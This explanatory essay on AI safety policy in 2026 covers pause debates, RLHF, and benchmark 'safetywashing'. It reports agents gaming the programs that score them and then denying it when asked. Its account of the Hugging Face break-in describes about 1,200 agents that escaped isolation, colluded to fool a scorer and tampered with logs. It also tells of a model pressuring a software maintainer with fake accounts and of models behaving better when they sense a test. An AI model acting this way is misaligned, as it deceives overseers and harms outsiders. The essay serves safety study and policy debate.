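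### Did safeguards improve too?

The leading developers' models have improved on cheating. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. In one test, agents do ordinary tasks that they could fake, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the newer Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. With so few runs, the true rate for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, but even 7.8% is little more than half of Opus 5's rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%.

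Google's newest models, the Gemini 4 models, also did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheating in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs compared with 62.8%. Flash is a cheaper line of models, so part of that difference may not reflect progress. Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs, and the four open-weight models in 16.6% to 44.1%. Methods that make agents more honest evidently exist, but many developers either don't have them or don't use them.

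Safeguards against misuse looked strong against a single attempt but much weaker against persistent attackers. Attempts to get help with biological weapons got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 2.9% of the time. If attempts succeeded independently, someone who made 24 of them would have an even chance of getting through at least once, though an account review might stop them first.

The UK AI Security Institute's measurements are less encouraging. In July 2026 it reported that all five frontier models it tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In August Stokel-Walker reported, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted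 malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer.

The institute later replayed that scenario with other models and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often. Their outputs also referred more often to being tested, so the drop in attacks could be partly due to better detection of tests. Gray Swan's results may have the same weakness.

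Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't stop it. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, the harshest warning cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed by cheating. Four cheated more under some of the warnings, and the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's computers. NIST, the US standards agency, had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from a similar benchmark. The two audits covered different models and counted cheating differently, so the higher rate doesn't prove that models cheat more than they used to.

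So some safeguards improved within a single generation of models, and by a factor of three or more at the best companies. No public data tracks them over the same two years as METR's chart, so the speeds can't be compared directly. The number of harmful acts also depends on how much work agents do. If their cheating rate falls to a third but they do ten times as much work, the total number of times they cheat will more than triple.

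### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began as cheating of this kind, on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

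OpenAI had put the agents in separate test environments, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary that within four hours agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then collaborated for days on ways to make the automatic scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

A cheating rate measured on one agent at a time would not have predicted this. If each of 1,200 isolated agents had a 0.8% chance of finding a cheat, about ten would find one. Once agents can talk to each other, any one of those ten can share the cheat with all the rest. Safeguards for single agents therefore need to work much better, or developers need separate safeguards for groups. The Singapore consensus still lists safeguards for groups as a research problem.

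The incident changed how companies and evaluators work together. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day that the outside investigators published their 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had already documented dozens of other cases across the major AI companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants companies to log such cases systematically and have the worst ones investigated for their underlying causes. Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

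Both reports came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended, which is quick for an accident investigation. At METR's doubling time, the models' time horizon grew by about a third in that time.

### What Amodei would do with the time

The incident was one of two reasons Amodei changed his mind about slowing down. The other was that he thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

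METR's public chart doesn't clearly show such a break, since the horizon was growing about tenfold a year both early and late in 2026. But the chart covers only models that the public can use, and Amodei can see what happens inside Anthropic. METR has also looked inside Anthropic, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, though it had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly.

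Amodei once argued against a pause because he thought the models of 2023 were too weak for alignment researchers to learn much from them, so nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He now says current models offer almost endless insight into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. The Hugging Face agents are evidence for this, because they did on their own what safety researchers once had to imagine.

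This argument could justify waiting forever, since next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. Amodei needs the stronger claim that current models are already informative enough and that the next ones may be too dangerous to study slowly. His fear of a swarm that could take over the internet within six to twelve months supports the second part of that claim.

AI could keep improving at a slower pace and still leave an extra year. If that swarm is twelve months away at today's pace, halving the pace would delay it by a year. The time horizon would then double about every seven months, roughly its average pace from 2019 to 2025. If the swarm is only six months away, an extra year would require slowing to a third of today's pace, or a doubling time of about 11 months. The first slowdown sounds bearable, since few people thought AI progress was slow in 2024. The extra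 year would still be wasted if companies spent it on better products.

### One or two years, or many

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown rather than one or two. Lifland doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. The US lead over China is much shorter than the delay the group wants, so the group favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, it would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

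Part of the disagreement is about how much risk to accept. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and each year of safety research halves what remains. Two years would cut it to 5%, which fits Amodei's claim in September that the time could greatly reduce the risk. Getting it below 0.1% would take about eight years. Lifland reads Amodei's second essay as suggesting that the right choices could make the risk very small without much international help. That would require much faster progress or a much lower starting risk than in this example.

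The rest of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is, which nobody can measure yet. If current models go wrong mainly because of sloppy training, fixing the training might take a year. If researchers still lack a basic theory of what goals a model has, two years of experiments on GPT-6 could leave them with a long list of failures and no general fix. The mixed record of interpretability research makes Lifland's doubts reasonable, but it doesn't show whether alignment would take four years or forty.

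Longer delays are also harder to maintain. Carlsmith warns that better algorithms would make any computing power that escaped the limits more potent every year. Simply stopping is the easiest rule to write, but a long stop would also need continued safety research and an institution to decide when development could safely resume. Countries might have to share algorithms and other secrets to decide this jointly. If a stop can't hold for many years, governments have to settle these questions early. Carlsmith doesn't rule out an effort on that scale, because political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

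### Safety research done by AI

Even if AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, as opponents of a slowdown can argue it will, that is not enough for safeguards to keep up. In the earlier invented example based on Carlsmith's model, capabilities grow four times as fast as safeguards and use up the safety margin in two years. If AI doubles both rates, the margin lasts one year. Capabilities outgrow safeguards at the same capability level as before, but a year earlier, so hospitals, courts and software maintainers have half as long to prepare. To keep the margin from shrinking in this example, AI would have to speed up safety research four times as much as capability research.

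There are reasons to expect the opposite. Developers have made models good at programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This works best when a computer can check the answer quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where it is harder to apply. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, and cautions that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

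Capability researchers often know within days whether an idea worked, because the new model scores higher or costs less to run. Safety results can be harder to check, since a model trained to have no hidden goals can get a perfect test score and still have them. Suppose AI makes the easily checked part of research ten times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest. If that part is 80% of capability research but only 40% of safety research, capability research becomes 3.6 times as fast and safety research 1.6 times as fast. These percentages are guesses, but however fast AI makes the checkable part, the rest soon limits the overall speedup.

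METR tested this on a piece of safety research by asking models to design new AI evaluations that its staff could use. The staff judged none of them good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at designing evaluations too. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". OpenAI found a similar weakness in its own data, where its models do worse on the real tasks its employees give them than on METR's original, checkable tasks.

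AI has done better at safety work that has a clear test of success. An attack on a classifier either gets the forbidden answer or doesn't, and Anthropic's automated attacker matched hundreds of paid outsiders ahead of schedule. AI also wrote nearly all the code for ErnestScribbler's check of METR's trend. ErnestScribbler and the AI developed the analysis ideas together, and a person wrote the article and took responsibility for what it meant.

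Safety research done by AI matters, and companies could quickly get more of it by giving safety a larger share of their chips. This could ease the field's shortage of people, because AI labour is much easier to buy than experienced researchers are to hire.

When models cheat, the unchecked part of the work takes more human effort. In the study by Kouremetis, models appeared to pass 41.5% of their tasks, but without cheating they solved only 26.1%. More than a third of the apparent successes were false. Finding them required auditing 1,518 records one by one, even though the tasks had known answers. If an AI system reports a way to prevent deception, there is no answer key for checking it, and a deceptive model may have reasons to get it wrong. Somebody then has to read the work closely, and the people who can do that are already in short supply.

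METR has too few tasks that depend on judgment to predict how fast models will improve at them. Matt Putz of METR says such tasks are much harder to study, and especially to quantify. Anyone who expects AI to solve alignment in time has a strong reason to fund more of these tasks now, since a year of results would show whether the models' research had improved from "borderline" to usable.

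## Should a safety-minded company stop building stronger models?

Much alignment research takes place inside companies that are also building stronger models. These companies can argue that new problems, such as models recognising when they are being tested, often show up first in the strongest models, which outsiders rarely get full access to. They can also argue that if the careful companies stopped, careless ones would take the lead. Critics reply that anyone who means well could use the same reasoning to justify building almost anything.

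### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In his October 2026 essay *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander defends continuing to build stronger models. He defines supporters of SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") as people who think companies that take alignment seriously must stop, regardless of what their competitors do. They also think that employees who take it seriously should resign, even if they work on alignment, and that a country that takes it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects other countries to keep racing.

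Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with Alexander's essay but sets out its argument step by step. Alexander thinks the best plan is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. It probably won't happen, so a large share of humanity's chances lie in Plan C, in which somebody makes AI safe without a pause. A pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology to check compliance, while Plan C needs companies that care about alignment. Alexander therefore wants people to work for the pause while preparing for Plan C. He thinks a careful company that stops alone would wreck that preparation and even make a global pause less likely.

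An example with invented numbers shows when this reasoning works. Suppose a global pause has a 15% chance of happening, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with a pause and 50% without one. The overall chance of survival is 56%, and about three-quarters of that comes from Plan C. Now suppose that if the careful companies stop alone, the chance of a global pause rises to 20%, but the chance of surviving without one falls to 40%. The overall chance of survival then falls to 50%.

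If the chance of surviving without a pause started at only 5%, the same stop would raise the overall chance from about 18% to 21%. In this example, stopping alone is the better choice whenever that starting chance is below about 21%. So people who think alignment is hopeless in a race have good reason to disagree with Alexander, even if they accept the rest of his argument.

Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may well not happen, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that stopping hurts Plan C that much. He is unsure of the effect, though he expects reasonable versions of stopping to help Plan C slightly. If stopping left the 50% in the example unchanged, the overall chance would rise to 58%.

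### What a six-month lead buys

Vitalik Buterin summarises Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under the plan, the careful companies widen their lead until AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent. They then agree on a pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last possible moment before a careless competitor catches up.

Suppose a careful company has a six-month lead, meaning its competitor would need six months to catch up at today's pace. The table adds, one at a time, several factors that could shorten the time the company has for alignment.

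| What shortens the lead (invented figures) | Time left for alignment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months |
| AI doubles the competitor's research speed | 3 months |
| The careful company takes a month to realise that it should stop | 2 months |
| It releases two weeks early, in case the competitor is closer than it looks | 6 weeks |
| Half of its researchers keep working on products | 6 weeks at half strength |

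The first loss wouldn't matter if AI also doubled the speed of alignment research, but AI may well speed up capability research more. A thief who copied the model's weights could wipe out the whole lead in a day.

Six months is also a generous assumption. A Chinese model trailed American ones by roughly six months in October 2026, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are much closer to one another. A company that is only weeks ahead of its nearest competitor has to persuade that competitor to pause as well. If three companies each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all three agreed would be 51%.

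The competitor's progress also determines the release date. After six weeks, a company following Plan C would have to either release its system, whether or not its researchers thought it was safe, or let the careless competitor release first.

### Irving's trial pause

Irving accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the proposal that one company stop on its own. In the version Irving prefers, a leading developer announces that it has stopped capability research, either only the largest training runs or smaller experiments too. It keeps its capability researchers and moves them to alignment or products. If other developers don't pause in response, it resumes training.

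The company would define the pause itself. This is much easier than negotiating a definition, because the company can build the rules around its own teams and projects. It would then work with other companies and governments to strengthen the definition and adapt it to their work.

A trial like this sets a company back less than it seems to, because its staff keep doing useful work. Suppose a company with a six-month lead pauses for two months, and a month of alignment research today is worth half as much as a month just before AI becomes dangerous. If nobody follows, the company gives up two of the later, more valuable months and gains the equivalent of one, for a net loss of one month. If the others follow and everyone pauses for another year, it gains the equivalent of six more months, for a net gain of five. The trial is then worth running if the chance that the others will follow is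 more than about one in six.

Alexander would rather have companies promise to pause if their competitors do. Such a promise sounds easier to get than an unconditional pause, since no company has to stop until all of them agree to. Irving disagrees, because to keep it a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and why. A competitor might cancel its largest training run but keep buying chips and testing new algorithms. Managers could argue for months about whether that counts as a pause, and companies don't usually make big decisions on that kind of evidence.

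Irving's own plan has the same difficulty later, when the company has to decide whether enough others have followed. But by then it has already paused, and its competitors have seen it do so. With a conditional promise, companies can keep waiting for each other and never pause.

### Who can afford precautions

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes an economic case against stopping. Companies can reduce the risk by monitoring their models more closely during training, or by delaying whenever something looks dangerous. Both cost money, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the essay, though Decker says the views are independent.)

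Suppose two companies sell equally good models that cost $1.00 per unit to run, and competition has pushed the price down to $1.05. If one adds monitoring that raises its costs by 20%, about the increase OpenAI reports, it loses 15 cents on every unit. But if its model is clearly better and sells for $1.50, it can pay for the monitoring and still make 30 cents.

This explains why a lead helps, but not why a company would use it for safety. The company with the better model could skip the monitoring and put all 50 cents into building its next model. Governments could also require the same monitoring from both companies, which would solve the problem without either needing a lead. Both would then have costs of $1.20, and the price would rise to cover them.

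Decker also thinks it is too early to pause. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years, partly because the AI would lack the robots it needed to keep itself running afterward. OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse, which looks rather silly today, and Decker expects people to feel the same about a pause in 2026. Amodei's fear of AI agents taking over the internet within a year doesn't directly contradict Decker's timeline, since a takeover could be a disaster without killing everyone. But if that fear is justified, it is a reason not to wait three years before pausing.

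Decker also argues that people will never know for certain that they have solved alignment, so a pause that lasts until they are certain will never end. This is a fair objection to a pause with that condition, but it is also a problem for Plan C, because the company with six weeks for alignment couldn't know whether six weeks had been enough.

### Is Plan C just racing?

Buterin thinks Plan C is basically the same in practice as an open race for dominance. In both cases, people argue that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they should build it first.

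Buterin's objection is moral and draws on Alexander's earlier writing. Alexander once distinguished weapons that work better for people who are in the right, such as logical argument, from weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Racing seems to be the second kind. The managers of a Chinese company who sincerely thought American companies were reckless could adopt Plan C as written. Each side would then speed up because of the other, and neither would get much of a lead to use.

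Alexander's reply appears in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He repeats that his first choice is a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the careful companies. He accepts that they might fail to agree, but doesn't see why the better side should then surrender. He says war is evil, but he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army or want a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

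Pace answers with other analogies. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

The analogies differ in whether the better side itself creates the danger. A careful AI company could destroy the world if its own model turned out to be misaligned, and it also brings the dangerous period closer for everybody, whereas Ukraine's army doesn't endanger the world by defending Ukraine. Pace's comparisons fit better in this respect, but they assume that somebody has the power to stop both groups, and Alexander is asking what to do if nobody does.

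Buterin is right that a company following Plan C would look just like one that was simply racing, until it stopped. Before then, outsiders couldn't tell from the company's speed whether it was following the plan.

### How competitors respond

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their training in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning on 18 August. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

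On 30 November, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The delay was not a response to an incident, and the company's smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

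Neither case is a good test of whether competitors would follow. OpenAI's broader stop in September lasted only 11 days and dealt with OpenAI's own problem, while Anthropic's delay is too recent to judge. Anthropic's delay is the closest to Irving's proposal because the company used its own rules to choose what to delay, but the delay doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

*Coordinated Pausing* had already proposed that all frontier developers pause certain work whenever one of them discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They would resume after analysing the capabilities and taking adequate precautions. OpenAI's pause covered only its own models, but if the big companies had adopted such a scheme, its September incident might have stopped training at several of them.

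The best evidence that competitors might follow is still what they have said. Three heads of rival companies endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but endorsing it required almost nothing of them, and Mark Zuckerberg objected.

Competitors might also slow down without meaning to. Some of them use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cited a US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If distillation matters a lot, competitors would find it easier to catch up with a company that had stopped than to overtake it. One company's stop would then slow the frontier more than Alexander's argument suggests, but only if the other leading companies weren't releasing stronger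 models to copy.

### Do researchers need the newest models?

Some safety research clearly doesn't need stronger models. Using open-weight models, researchers have filtered training data, found signals that a model recognises a test, and tried out defences against tampering. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that several people had already questioned whether alignment research needs larger models.

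Other problems are hard to study on weak models. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that found a way to communicate and cheat together were capable enough to break into another company. Much weaker agents might not have managed that, so researchers could have missed the problem.

But a company that stops training keeps the models it has already built. If it is six months ahead, its researchers will still have the strongest models for about six months. After that, they would depend on competitors for access, or on weaker open-weight models. The need for strong models is therefore a much better objection to stopping alone for years than to a two-month trial. The objection is also weaker if Amodei is right that researchers can still learn a lot from today's models.

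### Whether a visible stop changes politics

Mowshowitz thinks people who quit major AI companies and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. Grace thinks many people around her are too afraid of involving the public, whose reaction they treat as wildly unpredictable.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that after one resignation went viral, social media users began attacking former employees and organisations that warn about AI, accusing them of running a paid campaign to promote left-wing agendas or entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston found that industry insiders and political groups did much to spread these accusations, which influenced several politicians and the White House.

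So a visible exit can get the attention of people in power but also help the other side to organise. Nobody can say which effect was larger. The backlash came within weeks of the reports on the Hugging Face break-in and Amodei's call for a slowdown, both of which would have stirred up opposition anyway.

Alexander is also right to worry about losing safety staff through resignations. AI companies probably employ only a few hundred altogether, so losing 50 would seriously weaken their safety work. A company that paused as Irving proposes would keep its safety staff, and it would probably attract more attention than any single resignation. No frontier developer has yet paused indefinitely to put pressure on the others, so the political effect of such a pause is a guess.

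### Will the lead be spent on safety?

Alexander's plan fails if the careful companies never stop to use their lead, and their record so far is mixed. OpenAI reportedly gave its team for aligning superintelligence far less compute than it had promised. Anthropic tells investors it won't slow down alone. But Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to defenders first. Both companies have now delayed some training.

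These sacrifices were small. OpenAI would have had to repair its containment anyway, and forecasters think Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Under Plan C, a company would have to stop just before finishing what might be the most valuable product ever made, with a competitor close behind. The people making that decision would also have spent years telling themselves they had to stay ahead.

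A company that wants others to trust its plan could decide earlier, by publishing the level of capability at which it will stop and the share of its chips it will then move to alignment, and letting outsiders check both. Irving's point about ambiguous evidence applies here too. A company is more likely to keep a promise that depends on its own test results than one that depends on guessing what a competitor will do.

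## Can safety research make AI more dangerous?

Safety research can raise the risk from AI if it also makes models more capable, or if it makes a badly aligned model look safe enough to release. Funders may also waste money on capability research labelled as safety. The best-known case of safety research making models more capable is a training method that alignment researchers developed and that later helped make ChatGPT a success.

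### Learning from human feedback

After its initial training, a language model only continues text. If someone types a question, it may add more questions, because its training data contains many lists of questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to answer instead.

People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

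1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

where *d* is A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A leads by two points, it is 88%. During training, the reward model then rates the language model's answers in place of people, and it can score far more of them than people could ever read.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, explains why he considered it alignment work. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train a model on people's judgements of its actions, but most researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive for this to be practical. Christiano expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can't always tell whether an action is good, and a model might behave well until it was too late to stop it. But debate and other proposed remedies also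 rely on human judgements, so researchers first had to get the basic method working. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people from the start instead of simulated feedback. Geoffrey Irving later built the team that applied RLHF to language models.

### Days, weeks or months

Christiano argues that RLHF did little to speed up AI. Safety researchers are a small share of the field and aren't trying to advance capabilities, so their accidental contributions should be small too. Others would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more useful. Without it, the public would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once people noticed. He guesses that his work at OpenAI sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

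In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic put the effect much higher, thinking that RLHF was about the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3 and that ChatGPT was much easier for the public to use. He thought OpenAI could have got a similar result by training the model to imitate good conversations.

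Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, soon became a rough test case. It was apparently trained with the next best method, and the critic called the result "economically unviable". This is evidence against Christiano's view, although another commenter was only guessing about how Sydney was trained.

By the end of the discussion, Christiano estimated that AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. METR's time horizon now doubles in about 16 weeks, so the upper estimate is a serious loss of time. But that estimate is for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was only part of it.

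Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) rejects Christiano's defence. Conjecture argues that a small gain early in a period of exponential growth has large effects later, and that many small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own. It also thinks that revealing what existing models can do is another way of advancing capabilities. For example, the trick of asking models to reason step by step took a few years to spread beyond a small circle of users. Once it was public, companies began training models to reason that way.

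The argument about exponential growth is weaker than it looks. If capabilities double every year, a discovery that makes models 5% better brings every later milestone forward by about 26 days, however early the discovery comes and even though the gap in capability keeps growing. The time lost grows only if the discovery also speeds up later progress, for instance by attracting investors. If progress stayed 2% faster, a milestone ten years away would arrive about ten weeks sooner. ChatGPT probably had some effect of this kind, because it drew in money and competitors.

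Conjecture's argument about motives is more convincing. Researchers can win money and prestige by advancing capabilities, so they will find it easier to think of reasons to do so than reasons not to. Conjecture therefore wants overwhelming evidence before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of alignment.

Christiano gives a better argument against his early work on RLHF. He had expected follow-up methods such as debate to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about 100 times larger. He could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on research that worked at a smaller scale. He also thinks there is a stronger case that safety-minded people did harm by helping to train language models at all than by developing RLHF.

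Most safety research probably has a much smaller effect on capabilities than RLHF did. Safety work gets about 6% of Anthropic's research compute. If a chip used for safety work contributed a tenth as much to capabilities as a chip used for capability research, safety work would speed up the company's capability progress by only about 0.6%. But this is an average, and the rare project that removes an obstacle to selling AI could have a much larger effect.

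### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company can also report progress on safety when it has only built a more capable model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this could happen. For each of 26 chat models, they combined scores on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects like mathematics and common sense, into one capability score. This score is a weighted sum, with weights chosen to spread the models out as much as possible, and it captured about 71% of the variation in their benchmark scores. The researchers then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on safety benchmarks.

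Their measure, Spearman's correlation, compares rankings. With *n* models, and *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here is an invented example with five models, where rank 5 is the most capable or the safest.

| Model | Capability | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks | Not flattering users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
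| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Correlation with capability | | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.9 |

For truthfulness, only B and C differ in rank, each by one place. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A company could climb the truthfulness ranking just by training a bigger model. Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and in this example capability is only weakly related to how well a model resists them. Flattery gets worse as models become more capable, so reducing it requires specific work.

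Ren and colleagues found all three patterns in real benchmarks.

| What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers questions about long passages (used in research on scalable oversight) | 0.89 |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Holds conversations that people would like | 0.79 |
| Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
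| Resists one type of automated jailbreak | −0.28 |
| Doesn't flatter users | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, two capability benchmarks correlated at about 0.68 on average. About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. The results in the middle of the table are weaker evidence, because with 26 unrelated models, chance alone could produce a correlation of up to about 0.4, positive or negative.

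A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and the study compared two common measures of it. One had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, while the other, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score, where lower is better, adds a calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is always certain and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better score of 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10 because it is more accurate.

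Ren and colleagues advise researchers to spend less time on problems that larger models will probably solve anyway. This is sensible, but a safety property's correlation with capability doesn't show whether it will improve enough or in time. Truthfulness could rise steadily with capability and still be too low when somebody puts a model in charge of a power grid. Ren and colleagues are also too harsh on scalable oversight. Researchers in that field use the question sets to see whether a weak supervisor can get correct answers out of a stronger model, so they aren't trying to improve a model's own score.

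Greater capability can now also raise safety scores because newer models are better at recognising tests, and some may behave well only when they notice one.

Ren and colleagues blame the mislabelling of capability work as safety research partly on companies that want to look responsible and researchers who want grants. People also tend to assume that anything a well-known safety team publishes is safety research. With over $1 billion in grants on offer in 2026, researchers have a much stronger incentive to relabel capability work than they did when the study came out.

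### Good behaviour as false reassurance

Safety research can even do harm by partly succeeding. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) summarizes a dispute about "prosaic alignment", or aligning AI systems built with existing methods. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) credits a 2016 essay by Christiano with founding this approach.

Critics of prosaic alignment say that companies can't release a model until it behaves acceptably, so the research helps them release stronger models sooner, even though its methods probably won't work on superintelligence. They add that it makes "warning shots" rarer, meaning frightening but survivable incidents that might persuade people to pause. Supporters reply that some of the lessons may carry over to superintelligence. At the very least, they expect prosaic alignment to make the next one or two generations of models safe enough to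 help with alignment research.

The Hugging Face break-in supports the critics' point about warning shots. It was one of Amodei's two reasons for calling for a slowdown, and he might have called for it later if OpenAI's agents had behaved a little better. But relying on warning shots is risky, because one of them might not be survivable.

Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, doubts that companies would slow down if they couldn't align their models. With so much money at stake, Halberstadt expects them to find superficial fixes that seem to work but fail disastrously in unfamiliar situations. Halberstadt is probably right that companies wouldn't accept long delays. But OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days after a containment failure, so visible problems can slow a company down a little.

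People who understand the technical problem are less easily reassured by today's models than politicians and customers, who mostly see only how those models behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

A safeguard can reassure people and make them less likely to slow down, and whether this outweighs its benefit depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 40% chance of alarming people enough to slow down, which would cut the risk to a quarter of its original level. The overall risk is 7%. If a safety project lowers the 10% to 8% but also makes the model look safer, reducing the chance of a slowdown to 30%, the overall risk falls to 6.2%. If the project is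 mostly cosmetic and lowers the 10% only to 9.5%, with the same effect on the chance of a slowdown, the overall risk rises to about 7.4%.

The worst projects improve how a model looks much more than they improve its goals. Testing, by contrast, exposes problems before an accident does. Christiano particularly favors experiments that reproduce feared failures on a small scale, such as an agent that behaves well until it can get away with cheating. He also points out that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study the problems it hides.

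### What cousin_it and Herd concluded

Herd and cousin_it discussed this problem in November 2026 as part of the larger question of how to divide money and effort between alignment and slowing AI down. Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), written by an AI model for a satirical website, summarizes their positions.

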